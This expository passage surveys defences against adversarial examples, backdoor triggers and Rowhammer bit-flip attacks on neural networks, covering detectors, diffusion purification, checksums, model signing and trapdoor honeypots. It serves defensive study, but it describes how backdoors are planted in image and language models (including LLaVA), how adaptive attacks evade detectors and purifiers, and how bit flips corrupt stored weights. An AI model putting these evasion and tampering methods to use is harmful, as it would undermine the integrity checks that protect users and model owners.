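Jin and colleagues conclude that the detectors, which other researchers designed for adversarial examples, work better on triggered inputs. This is mostly true of the three methods that use activations, but model mutation did worse on triggered inputs in three of the four cases. The watermark was the hardest trigger to detect, probably because it covers the whole image. Model mutation was also slow, taking 230 milliseconds per digit, while the other three detectors took less than 6 and the classification itself took 1.5.

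The tests favoured the detectors because Jin and colleagues tuned the noise levels to each model and used only one adversarial attack, Carlini–Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification and so produces examples close to the boundary. They did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. In the small classifier, such an attacker could use the adversarial input (0.75, 1.25, 0.25) or weaken the trigger to get (1, 1, 0.4). Both inputs score −1, as far from the boundary as the clean input, and heavy noise changes their labels about 25% of the time. Neither threshold would catch them without also rejecting many clean inputs.

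### Testing the input under small changes

A defender who cannot copy the model can alter the input instead. Feature squeezing, a detector of adversarial examples, reduces the number of colours in an image or smooths it, then compares the model's predictions before and after. A large difference suggests that the prediction depended on a fragile perturbation. In the small classifier, rounding each coordinate to a whole number turns the adversarial input (0.85, 1.15, 0.15) back into (1, 1, 0) and raises the score from −0.2 to 1. Rounding leaves the triggered input (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so the comparison does not reveal the trigger. Jin and colleagues observed this with images, where a smoothing filter left the triggers visible and hardly changed the model's confidence.

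STRIP and SCALE-UP detect triggered inputs by looking for predictions that change too little when the input is altered. STRIP blends the input with various clean images and measures the entropy of the resulting predictions (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023, *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*). With ten classes, the entropy is 3.3 bits if the model gives them all equal probability and 0 if it gives one class a probability of 1. Blending normally makes predictions uncertain, so low entropy suggests that a trigger is determining the label. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values by several factors and checks how consistently the model predicts the same label. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works when the model can be accessed only through an interface.

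Feature squeezing and STRIP thus use opposite thresholds, as do the two stages of model mutation. STRIP and SCALE-UP rely on the trigger still working after the input is changed, which is likely for a solid patch but less so for a faint pattern. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that triggers tailored to each input can evade detectors used at prediction time, and that these detectors cause delays and false alarms.

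Some methods try to correct the label instead of rejecting the input. Region-based classification adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common prediction, which can also support formal guarantees. If an adversarial example is near the decision boundary, most of its noisy copies may be classified correctly. Jin and colleagues found that this method fails on triggered inputs because most of their noisy copies still receive the attacker's label.

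### Outliers among hidden activations

When an attacker relabels poisoned training images as the target class, a network often still represents them differently from the genuine images of that class. To detect this difference, activation clustering compresses the activations of each class to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters. If the class contains poisoned images, they may form their own cluster. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the activations of a class vary most, then removes the images furthest from the class average along that direction.

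If a share p of a class is poisoned and the poison shifts the activations by a distance Δ, the variance in the direction of the shift rises by p(1 − p)Δ². If the clean images have a variance of 1 in that direction and Δ is 5, poisoning 10% of the class raises the variance to 3.25, but poisoning 1% raises it only to 1.25. Even at 10%, spectral signatures will miss the poison if the clean images have a variance of 9 in some other direction, because the method will use that direction instead.

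SPECTRE corrects for this natural variation. It estimates the spread of the clean activations with robust statistics, which a minority of outliers cannot distort much. It then rescales the activations so that the clean spread is about equal in every direction. In the example, the variance of 9 shrinks to 1, and the direction with variance 3.25 stands out.

All these filters work only if poisoned and clean images have different activations. Activation clustering and spectral signatures did badly on the adversarially trained networks that Weng and colleagues tested, and attackers can also design poisoned images whose activations resemble those of clean images. Yuan and colleagues therefore use gradients, which they compute for each image to measure how the score of its label would change with each activation. Poisoned and clean images of the target class may have similar activations, but their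 gradients point in different directions because the network maps very different images to the same label.

The filter by Yuan and colleagues picks a known clean reference image from each class and measures the angle between its gradient and that of every other image with the same label. A class with an unusually wide spread of angles is probably the attacker's target, and the filter removes the images whose gradients point away from the reference. They tested it against ten backdoor attacks and report better detection than earlier filters based on activations. The defender needs at least one clean image per class, and Yuan and colleagues used ten.

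At prediction time, the defender has only one suspicious input and must compare it with clean ones. Kernel density estimation takes the clean inputs with the same predicted label, measures the distance d to each of them in the last hidden layer, and averages exp(−d²/σ²), where σ sets the scale. A low average means that the input is far from the others. Local intrinsic dimension uses the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest clean inputs with that label:

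LID = −[ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

The estimate is 1.7 if the distances to the four nearest neighbours are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 26 if they are 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4. An input far outside a cluster produces the second pattern, because all its neighbours are about equally distant. With both of these methods, Jin and colleagues use the same threshold for adversarial and triggered inputs, because both kinds of input are outliers. But the defender can't tell from an alarm which attack is under way, or whether the model contains a backdoor.

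### Cleaning adversarial examples with diffusion models

Rejecting an input leaves the user without an answer, so some defenders try to clean the input instead. Simple transformations such as JPEG compression can erase small perturbations, but they offer little protection against an attacker who expects them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested this on pages that an attacker had altered to mislead an AI agent. An attack that took the defence into account reduced accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% when the defence was JPEG compression, and from 39.6% to 12.1% when it was added random noise.

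DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step. The defender first adds noise ε to the suspicious image x:

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε.

The added noise hides the attacker's perturbation, and a smaller α means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise, filling in details that fit a natural image, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Neither model needs retraining for a particular attack.

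Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. For a single image and a perturbation of Euclidean length |δ|, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two noisy distributions is α|δ|² / (2(1 − α)), where α falls as more noise is added. With α = 0.9, the divergence is 0.045 for a perturbation of length 0.1 and 4.5 for one of length 1. To hide the larger perturbation equally well, the defender would have to lower α to about 0.08. The noisy image would then keep only 29% of the original signal, and the diffusion model might turn it into a convincing picture of something else.

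In the original tests, DiffPure seemed to outperform adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet classifier, it had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. It also worked against several kinds of attack at once, as the next table shows for a ResNet-50.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Pixel changes up to 8/255 | Euclidean length up to 1 | Spatial distortion |
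|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on pixel changes | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on spatial distortion | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

The robust accuracies for DiffPure depend on how well the attacker computes gradients through the cleaning step. A common shortcut runs the real cleaning step but computes the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this shortcut is effective against JPEG compression, which changes images only slightly, but much less effective against diffusion models. Computing the exact gradient requires going back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation for the gradient.

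*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this choice because the adjoint method is only as accurate as its numerical solver. *NADD* (2026) also warns that the method can overstate robust accuracy. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) added a loss at intermediate steps of the diffusion process and reduced the robust accuracy of diffusion defences by over 20% on CIFAR-10 and over 10% on ImageNet, compared with earlier attacks.

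DiffBreak, a 2025 attack by Kassis and colleagues, produced the most damaging result. It makes smooth, low-frequency changes that resemble natural variation in images, so the diffusion model tends to leave them in place. In tests reported in *TARO* (2026), it reduced the robust accuracy of a version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%. This figure is not directly comparable with the original 70.64%, because DiffBreak limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes. Still, a defence meant for unforeseen attacks should handle such changes. *TARO* proposes a modified purifier that withstood the attack substantially better.

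Attacking a diffusion purifier takes far more computation than attacking a plain classifier. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a weakened purifier with only nine diffusion steps. The attack ran for two days on two data-centre GPUs and lowered accuracy to an average of 28.1% on 64 images that had been classified correctly. The computation required may deter some attackers, but the defender also needs extra computation for every image, and Nie and colleagues consider their method too slow for real-time use.

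### Cleaning away backdoor triggers

DiffPure was less successful against backdoors. *Mask and Restore* (2023) reports that DiffPure only partly cleaned triggered images and that the attack success rate remained high. This fits the calculation above, since a visible trigger changes the image much more than an adversarial perturbation does, so more noise is needed to hide it.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2023) present zero-shot image purification (ZIP) in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*. ZIP first blurs the image or converts it to greyscale to break up the trigger. A diffusion model then restores the lost detail, guided by the damaged image so that the result shows the same scene. The defender needs neither the weights of the model being defended nor any example images.

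If A is the blurring operation and A† enlarges the blurred image to its original size, any image x splits into two parts:

x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x.

The first part survives blurring, and the second is the detail that the diffusion model must supply. For a trigger p, the basic method leaves A†Ap in the cleaned image. If A averages blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, a single pixel with value 1 becomes four pixels with value 0.25. A solid 2 × 2 square that lines up with a block does not change.

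Stronger blurring therefore removes more triggers but loses more of the image. In tests on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the Blend attack still succeeded 26.11% of the time with blocks of 2 × 2. Blocks of 4 × 4 reduced the success rate to 8.35%, with a clean accuracy of 81.42%. Blocks of 8 × 8 reduced it only slightly further, to 7.69%, but clean accuracy fell to 71.03%.

The table shows averages over BadNets, Blend and a patch attack designed to survive shifts and resizing.

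| Dataset | Attack success rate, before → after ZIP | Clean accuracy, before → after | Triggered images classified correctly after ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.56% → 5.87% | 82.62% → 77.23% | 72.47% |
| Traffic signs | 99.96% → 7.10% | 96.65% → 95.79% | 90.74% |
| Imagenette | 89.11% → 8.94% | 87.27% → 84.24% | 82.96% |

On CIFAR-10, blurring without the diffusion model reduced the attack success rate to 8.64%, but clean accuracy was only 51.98%. Most of the trigger removal therefore comes from blurring, and the diffusion model mainly restores accuracy. Jin and colleagues had concluded that input transformations generally fail against triggers. ZIP's results suggest that this is true of mild transformations, but that strong ones can work if a later step repairs the damage to the image.

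An attacker who knows about ZIP can use it in the attack. Shi and colleagues tested this by running triggered images through ZIP and using the results as poisoned training data. The model then learned to respond to the traces of the trigger that remain after cleaning. The original BadNets trigger succeeded 24.00% of the time on this model without any defence, but 79.89% of the time when the defender applied ZIP with the same transformations, blurring and greyscale. For Blend, the rate rose from 21.83% to 75.21%.

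Shi and colleagues recommend varying the transformation so that the attacker cannot predict it. Blurring alone reduced the attack success rate to 18.47% for BadNets and 28.83% for Blend, but greyscale alone left BadNets at 73.52%. Changing the transformation therefore helps only if the new one also removes the traces that the model has learned.

Later papers have found other weaknesses in ZIP. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to treating all triggers alike, and proposes removing them in order from most to least visible. *BadToken* (2025) tested ZIP on a backdoored version of LLaVA, a language model that can describe images. ZIP weakened the backdoor without eliminating it, and patch triggers often remained recognisable after cleaning. ZIP's repairs can also change what an image shows. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by guiding the restoration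 with tags that describe the image's content.

Cleaning can also target a particular part of the image. *Mask and Restore* looks for the trigger, covers it and fills in the gap. In Shi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this method reduced the success rate of BadNets to 1.12%, compared with 5.53% for their own method. It left the success rate at 99.88% for Blend, whose trigger covers the whole image and so has no single region to mask.

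### Newer detectors

Recent detectors have become more accurate, but often still target only one kind of attack. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng et al., 2025) presents TRAIT, which detects adversarial examples using copies of the model saved during training. TRAIT runs an input through about 100 of these copies and measures how far each copy's output is from the final model's prediction. How this gap changes over training differs between clean and adversarial inputs. TRAIT learns the normal pattern from clean inputs alone, so it does not need examples of any attack.

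TRAIT detected over 97% of adversarial examples across 12 attacks on image, text and audio models, while rejecting 1% of clean inputs. The same approach might work for backdoors, because networks often learn poisoned examples unusually early in training, which could leave a recognisable pattern. But Gao and colleagues designed TRAIT for adversarial examples, and a user who downloads a finished model would rarely have the saved copies it needs. The evidence that one detector can handle both kinds of malicious input therefore rests largely on the 2020 experiments by Jin and colleagues, which used fixed triggers and only one adversarial attack.

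### Weight attacks on unaltered inputs

None of these methods suits a weight attack that changes the model's answer to an ordinary input, because the input is clean. Abbasi and colleagues point out that the training data also contain no sign of an attack that tampers with a finished model. Cleaning the input can help if the weight attack installs a backdoor, because the attacker must then add a trigger to the input. ZIP does not depend on how the backdoor got into the model.

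Detectors that compare the input with the model's answer might also notice some weight attacks. If the flipped bits are all in the last layer, the hidden activations still resemble those of the true class, so kernel density estimation could flag the new label as a poor match. Model mutation could also work if the defender made the noisy copies before the attack. After the bit flip in the small classifier, nearly all the copies would still put (1, 1) in class A and disagree with the damaged model. Jin and colleagues tested neither possibility. The noisy copies would reveal the attack only because they preserve a rough record of the original weights, and a defender with such a record can check the weights directly without waiting for the affected input.

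## Protecting the stored weights

A defender can protect the stored weights by comparing them with a trusted record, or by storing or using them so that a flipped bit does less damage. The value of both approaches depends on how easily an attacker can flip bits, and experiments since 2025 suggest this is much easier than it previously seemed.

### How reading memory can change it

Computer memory holds each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory restores every row many times a second. Accessing a row also drains a little charge from the rows beside it. A Rowhammer attack accesses a row so often that a neighbouring cell loses enough charge to change its value before the memory next restores it.

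Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most neural networks. On NVIDIA's A6000 workstation card, they had to access a row at least 12,300 times within one refresh period. The card's memory has a defence that tracks frequently accessed rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only 16 rows per bank (a subdivision of the memory chip). Lin and colleagues overwhelmed it by accessing 17 or more rows, most of them decoys.

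This attack requires the attacker to share the GPU with the victim and get the victim's weights into a vulnerable part of memory. To place them there, the attacker looks for weak cells in its own share of the memory, then frees the block that contains one just before the victim's program allocates memory.

Lin and colleagues found only eight bit flips in the four memory banks they tested, but one was enough to ruin a model. The weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, each with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a mantissa that holds the digits. Flipping the top exponent bit of one weight reduced a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%, while flips in the mantissa had almost no effect. The attacker could not choose which weight to hit, but usually found a damaging placement within about eight random tries.

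A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, compared with about 16 in the first attack. The main change was to access the rows next to the target more often than the decoys. The attack produced no flips on the newer cards tested, or on cards with high-bandwidth memory, which NVIDIA uses in data-centre GPUs. All of these attacks were laboratory demonstrations, but they needed only permission to run ordinary programs on the GPU.

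### The number of flips an attacker needs

Most weights are close to zero, so flipping a weight's top bit can make it one of the largest in its layer.

The usual attack finds the most damaging bits by computing how strongly each bit affects the loss, trying the best candidate in each layer and keeping the flip that raises the loss most. It then repeats the search. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) recorded 1,000 such flips for each of two networks. The flipped bit was the most significant bit of a weight in every case for a ResNet-20 and in 91% of cases for a ResNet-18. Ten chosen flips reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from about 70% to 0.18%, whereas 100 random flips typically reduced it by less than one percentage point.

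In *HASHTAG*, Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) repeated the bit-flip attack 50 times on each of six image models with 8-bit weights, stopping when accuracy fell below random guessing. On average, the attack needed 3 bit flips for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, 8 for the ResNet-18, and 90 for the most resistant model, a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10.

Having far more weights has not made language models harder to damage. *BitFlipScope* (2025), which presents a way to locate and repair flipped bits in language models, describes an earlier attack in which three bit flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit LLaMA 3 model with 8 billion weights from 67.3% to 0%. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one flip can be enough, in both integer and floating-point models. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) also describes a one-flip attack, on the single large files in which people often store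 language models.

More specific goals can take more bit flips. *TFL* (2026) allowed up to 50 flips for a targeted attack on language models. The test machine's memory had about 5.5 million bits that Rowhammer could flip, so an attacker had many positions to choose from. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) makes a language model generate text endlessly by flipping bits in its router, the part that decides which of several subnetworks processes each piece of text.

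### Checksums and parity

The simplest way to check stored bits is to record in a single parity bit whether the number of ones among them is even or odd. Each flip switches the count between even and odd, so the parity changes exactly when the number of flips is odd.

RADAR builds on this idea. It divides the weights into groups, adds up the weights in each group to get a sum M, and stores two bits:

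S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2.

Flipping a top bit changes M by 128, so S_B works as a parity bit for the top bits. S_A detects two flips in the same direction, which change M by 256. The table shows how flips affect a group with weights 5, −3, 20 and −9.

| Flipped weights | Top bits | Parity | M | S_A, S_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 0, 1 | Even | 13 | 0, 0 |
| 5 → −123 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | Odd | −115 | 1, 1 |
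| 5 → −123 and 20 → −108 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Even | −243 | 1, 0 |
| 5 → −123 and −3 → 125 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | Even | 13 | 0, 0 |

A parity bit would detect only the single flip. RADAR also detects the two flips in the same direction, but it misses the pair in the last row because one weight falls by as much as the other rises.

To stop attackers from exploiting this gap, Li and colleagues use a secret key to choose which weights have their signs reversed before they are added up. If an attacker flips two top bits in one group, the changes then have only an even chance of cancelling out. Li and colleagues also group weights that are stored far apart, in a secret arrangement, so the attacker doesn't know which weights belong together.

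In tests on the ResNet-18, RADAR's check detected about 9.6 of every 10 bit flips. The check runs each time the processor fetches weights from memory, so RADAR can respond before the model uses them. When a group of weights fails, RADAR sets the whole group to zero, which does little harm because most of the weights were small. After ten flips, zeroing the failed groups raised accuracy from 0.18% to 66.33% with groups of 128 weights and to 60.69% with groups of 512. The undamaged model scored 69.79%.

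Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the checksum and adds ten more flips to cancel the first ten's effect on it. Detection dropped sharply when each group consisted of adjacent weights, but hardly at all when the weights in a group were spread out. The attacker can instead flip only the second-highest bits, which takes about 30 flips instead of 10 to do similar damage. A third signature bit detects these flips too.

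### Hashes and the cost of wider coverage

A hash condenses data of any length into a short value that should change whenever the data change. HASHTAG uses an 8-bit hash for each layer it protects. Starting from a fixed value, it processes the weights x₁, x₂, … in a secret order and updates the hash h with

hₙ = T(hₙ₋₁ ⊕ xₙ),

where ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit and T is a shuffled table of the numbers from 0 to 255. Different hash values never merge as long as the remaining weights are the same, so the method always detects a change to a single weight. If the attacker changes several weights in a layer, the later changes cancel the earlier ones with a probability of 1 in 256.

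To save time, HASHTAG checks only the layers where flips would raise the loss most. Checking one to five layers was enough to detect every attack on the six image models, with no false alarms. But those attacks were designed to ruin the model's overall accuracy, so they tended to hit the layers that HASHTAG protects. The attack by Bai and colleagues, which targets a single image, changes only weights in the last layer, so HASHTAG would miss it if it didn't check that layer. An attacker who knows which layers HASHTAG checks could also target the others, though this would probably take more flips.

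A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 has neither weakness if it covers the whole model. Even an attacker who knows the algorithm and every weight has no practical way to find a different set of weights with the same hash. The next table compares the options for a ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights, including the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a standard error-detecting code.

| Check | Coverage | Storage | Added time per prediction |
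|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR, 2 bits per 512 weights | Mainly top bits, all layers | 5.6 KB | 1.8% |
| CRC, 13 bits per 512 weights | All bits, all layers | 36.4 KB | 9.7% |
| HASHTAG, 8 bits per layer | All bits, two layers | 0.5 KB | 0.4% |
| SHA-256, one hash for the model | All bits, all layers | 32 bytes | Depends on how often it runs |

The times come from different hardware, so they are only a rough guide. A single hash for the whole model takes very little space, but the device has to read every weight to compute it. A mismatch doesn't show where the damage is, so the owner has to reload the whole model. Storing a separate SHA-256 hash for every 512 weights would locate the damage but take about 0.7 MB, over 100 times as much as RADAR. A device that computes the full hash only when it loads the model will miss any bits that flip afterwards, so it could also run a faster check during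 operation.

DeepAttest (Chen and colleagues, 2019) stores the reference in the weights themselves. The developer trains the model so that its weights contain a device-specific fingerprint, and a protected part of the processor checks for it before letting the model run. The main purpose is to stop unauthorised models from running on the device. A fingerprint spread over many weights may survive a few bit flips, so finding it is weaker evidence that the weights are intact than a matching hash.

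All of these checks work only if the attacker cannot change the reference or the program that makes the comparison. RADAR and HASHTAG keep their secrets in memory on the processor chip, where Rowhammer cannot reach them. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot take over the operating system. GPUThor makes that assumption less safe, because its attacker gained full control of the host computer and could then have switched off any check running there.

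### Making each flip less useful

Hardening a model against bit flips doesn't require a trusted reference. One defence trains the model on flipped bits, and another plants decoy neurons for the attacker to target. Several others change how the model stores its weights or produces its answer.

Binarised networks restrict each weight to −1 or +1, so no flip can make one weight much larger than the others. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that attacks meant to ruin overall accuracy need 40 to 300 times as many flips on these networks. However, the developer has to train the network from scratch, and binarised networks lost between 1.3 and 11.2 percentage points of clean accuracy in the paper's tests.

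Binarisation raised the success rate of Bai and colleagues' targeted attack on a single image from 57.6% to 100% on a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. A defence can therefore make one kind of weight attack much harder and another easier, just as adversarial training can make some backdoor attacks harder and others easier.

Wang and colleagues designed Aegis for these targeted attacks. They add small classifiers to the hidden layers of an existing network so an input can leave the network early. For each input, Aegis picks a few of these exits at random and uses the answer from the first one that is confident enough. An attacker who damages only the last layer has no effect on inputs that leave earlier. Wang and colleagues also train the added classifiers on activations from a copy of the network with flipped bits. Aegis leaves the original weights unchanged, and it reduced clean accuracy by less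 than two percentage points.

The next table shows success rates for attacks with up to 50 bit flips on a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10. TBT and ProFlip plant a backdoor by flipping bits, TBT in the last layer and ProFlip in any layer. The last column is for an attacker who knows how Aegis works and tries to damage all of its exits.

| Attack | No defence | Binarised weights | Aegis | Aegis, informed attacker |
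|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 100% | 100% | 6.3% | 60.8% |
| TBT | 70.7% | 94.8% | 19.9% | 31.1% |
| ProFlip | 96.9% | 99.4% | 19.8% | 38.4% |

Across four datasets and two networks, informed attacks succeeded between 10% and 61% of the time. These rates are far too high for a system that must not fail, but Wang and colleagues aim only to make attacks harder. ProFlip succeeded 58.3% of the time on one network with 500 bit flips, even though it was not adapted to the defence.

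The little evidence available suggests that Aegis does not help against adversarial examples, even though researchers had earlier proposed networks with several exits as a defence against them. In *An Empirical Study of Aegis*, Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested a ResNet-32 on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method. With changes of up to 0.15 per pixel, accuracy was 73.8% for the original network and 37.0% with Aegis. This was a student project with a weak attack on an easy dataset, so it shows only that the question needs proper testing. Conversely, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that adversarial training does not protect a model against bit flips.

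Output code matching makes a targeted attack easier to notice. An ordinary classifier has one output per class, so an attacker can redirect an image from class A to class B by changing only the weights for those two outputs. *Improving Robustness Against Stealthy Weight Bit-Flip Attacks by Output Code Matching* (Özdenizci and Legenstein, 2022) instead gives each class a code that partly overlaps with the others. If the codes for A, B and C are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), an attacker who wants to turn an A into a B has to lower the second output, which also makes the model less likely to recognise images of class C.

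A developer can add these codes to a trained model by replacing its output layer and fine-tuning it. Özdenizci and Legenstein found that this worked better than earlier defences that regularise the quantised weights. The codes offer little protection against an attacker who wants to ruin the model and doesn't care about being noticed.

Another option is to encode the stored bits, as *DeepNcode* (2024) does for networks with 4-bit and 8-bit weights. A randomised encoding could rotate the bits of each weight by a secret number of places. An attacker aiming for the top bit of an 8-bit weight would then hit it only one time in eight. The average change would be about 32 steps instead of 128, so the attacker would need more flips. The device has to decode each weight before using it, and the protection disappears if the attacker learns the rotation. The rotation should not be stored in ordinary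 memory. How easily a bit flips there depends partly on the bits around it, and Lin and colleagues point out in *GPUHammer* that attackers can use this to read data.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair small errors. NVIDIA's workstation cards appear to use one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. This can correct one flipped bit and detect two, but three or more flips can make the hardware "correct" the wrong bit. In the *GPUHammer* tests, Lin and colleagues found that turning on error correction slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. They concluded that it would stop their attack, which never produced two flips close together.

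GPUThor flips so many bits that some fall within the same 16 bytes. With error correction enabled on an A6000, Lin and colleagues caused about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each one crashed every program on the GPU and forced a reset. The corrupted data remained usable for up to 10 milliseconds before the crash, and the researchers used this interval to change the tables that control access to memory and then take over the host computer. The attacker was the GPU's only user in this setting. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

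NVIDIA had advised customers worried about Rowhammer to turn on error correction. It issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

Error correction still makes it much harder to change a chosen weight unnoticed. That requires three flips in the same 16 bytes, which Lin and colleagues found only once on the A6000 with error correction on. An attacker who controls the host is a greater danger, because they can rewrite the whole model without inducing bit flips in it. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger correcting codes and memory that counts how often a program accesses each row. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

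### Signed models and training records

Comparison works against bit flips because a correct copy of the weights exists from before the attack. After an alarm, the owner can reload that copy and restore the original model exactly. Backdoor repairs can't guarantee this, because the defender has to alter the weights without knowing what clean ones would look like. Checking the weights also protects any robustness the developer has trained into them. The attack in *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (2021) used bit flips to remove such robustness while keeping clean accuracy high.

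Model signing lets people who download a model make the same comparison. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of every file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the files come from the publisher and have not changed since they were signed. This protects against a website that distributes an altered copy, but not against bits that flip after the user loads the model.

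A signature also gives no protection against a backdoor that was in the model before signing. In the small classifier, a developer who doesn't know that the data were poisoned will sign the weights (2, −1, −5). All later checks will succeed, and the −5 will still send triggered inputs to class B. If a chance bit flip disabled the backdoor, the check would fail and the owner would restore the signed weights, including the backdoor.

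Adversarial examples don't change the weights, so the hash still matches during the attack. The defender would need a trusted copy of the input to compare against, which usually doesn't exist. Cameras that sign their photographs could help reveal pixels changed afterwards, but not a misleading sticker on a real road sign.

Developers can apply the same comparison to earlier stages by keeping provenance records. These list where each data file came from, its hash, the training code and settings, and the hashes of models saved during training, with each entry signed. If someone swaps a data file between collection and training, its hash no longer matches the recorded one. Recording the order of training examples could also expose an attacker who rearranges them to plant a backdoor. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the records show which models need repair or retraining.

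These records still depend on the data being clean when the developer first hashed it. If an attacker changes a web page before the developer collects it, the poisoned version becomes the reference, so the developer still needs the filters for suspicious training examples. The records also depend on honest signers and secure keys. Even then, a signature on a training log does not prove that this training run produced the model. An outsider could check by repeating the run, but this takes a lot of computation for a large model, and small differences in how parallel hardware rounds numbers can lead to different weights even when the log is accurate.

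## Decoy weaknesses planted by the defender

Checking every weight takes time, and a defender who checks only some of them has to guess which ones an attacker will change. To remove some of the guesswork, the defender can plant a decoy, a weakness that attackers are likely to find first, and watch it. Network administrators do the same with honeypots, fake targets set up to attract intruders. Researchers have built separate decoys for adversarial examples, bit flips and backdoors. All of them work because a search that follows the gradient tends to end at the easiest weakness.

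### Trapdoors for adversarial examples

An adversarial attack on a backdoored model often leads to the trigger. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, used this to the defender's advantage by planting backdoors of their own, which they call trapdoors. Each label gets its own trapdoor, a pattern of five small squares of random noise blended into the image at 10% strength. If Δ is the trapdoor for label y_t, the developer trains the model to minimise

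L(θ, x, y) + λ · L(θ, x + Δ, y_t).

The first term keeps clean images correctly classified, and the second makes the trapdoor work. The developer then runs many images with the trapdoor through the network and averages their activations just before the output probabilities. This average, S, is the trapdoor's signature. If g(x) stands for the same activations on an incoming image, the detector computes the cosine similarity

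cos(g(x), S) = g(x) · S / (|g(x)| |S|)

and rejects the image if the result is above a threshold.

Shan and colleagues tested six attacks on models for digits, traffic signs, small photographs and faces. When set to reject 5% of clean images, the detector caught at least 94% of adversarial examples. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.04%, even though the face model contained 1,283 trapdoors, one for each person. The false alarms are therefore a bigger drawback than the lost accuracy.

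The attackers in these tests knew nothing about the trapdoors. Shan and colleagues also proved that an input whose activations closely resemble the signature will very probably receive the trapdoor's label. The proof guarantees that the trapdoor works as a weakness, but they acknowledge that some attackers may not use it.

Suppose the owner of the small classifier planted the weight of −5 deliberately as a trapdoor and rejects any input whose third coordinate is above 0.1. An unsuspecting attacker with a budget of 0.4 submits (0.6, 1.4, 0.4), which is rejected. An attacker who knows about the trapdoor submits (0.6, 1.4, 0) instead. This input scores −0.2, so it is classified as B and not rejected. The trapdoor added an easier attack, which needs a budget of only 0.125, but the original attack still works for anyone with a budget above 1/3.

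### Carlini's attack and the reply

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, found such routes in real networks. His attack alternates between two kinds of step. While the model still classifies the image correctly, the attack moves towards a wrong label. Once the label is wrong, it moves to reduce the similarity to the signature. The two steps can undo each other, so Carlini removes from the first any movement that would affect the detector. If u is the gradient for misclassification and v the gradient of the similarity, the step follows

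u − (u · v / |v|²) v.

In the small classifier, this would leave the third coordinate alone and change only the other two.

With changes of up to 8/255, the attack reduced the detection rate to zero at a false alarm rate of 10%. Carlini needed two and a half hours, from first reading the code to the final result. Keeping the signature secret did not help either. An attacker can estimate it by running ordinary adversarial attacks on the model and averaging the resulting activations. The better a trapdoor attracts attacks, the more accurate this estimate should be.

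In the final version of their paper, published in 2020 after they had worked with Carlini, Shan and colleagues conceded that his attacks break the basic defence. They proposed comparing only a random 5% of the neurons, a sample the defender can change at any time, and planting several trapdoors per label. On MNIST, random sampling reduced the success rate of an attacker who knew the exact signature from nearly 90% to about 40%. Carlini did not test the amended defence in his paper.

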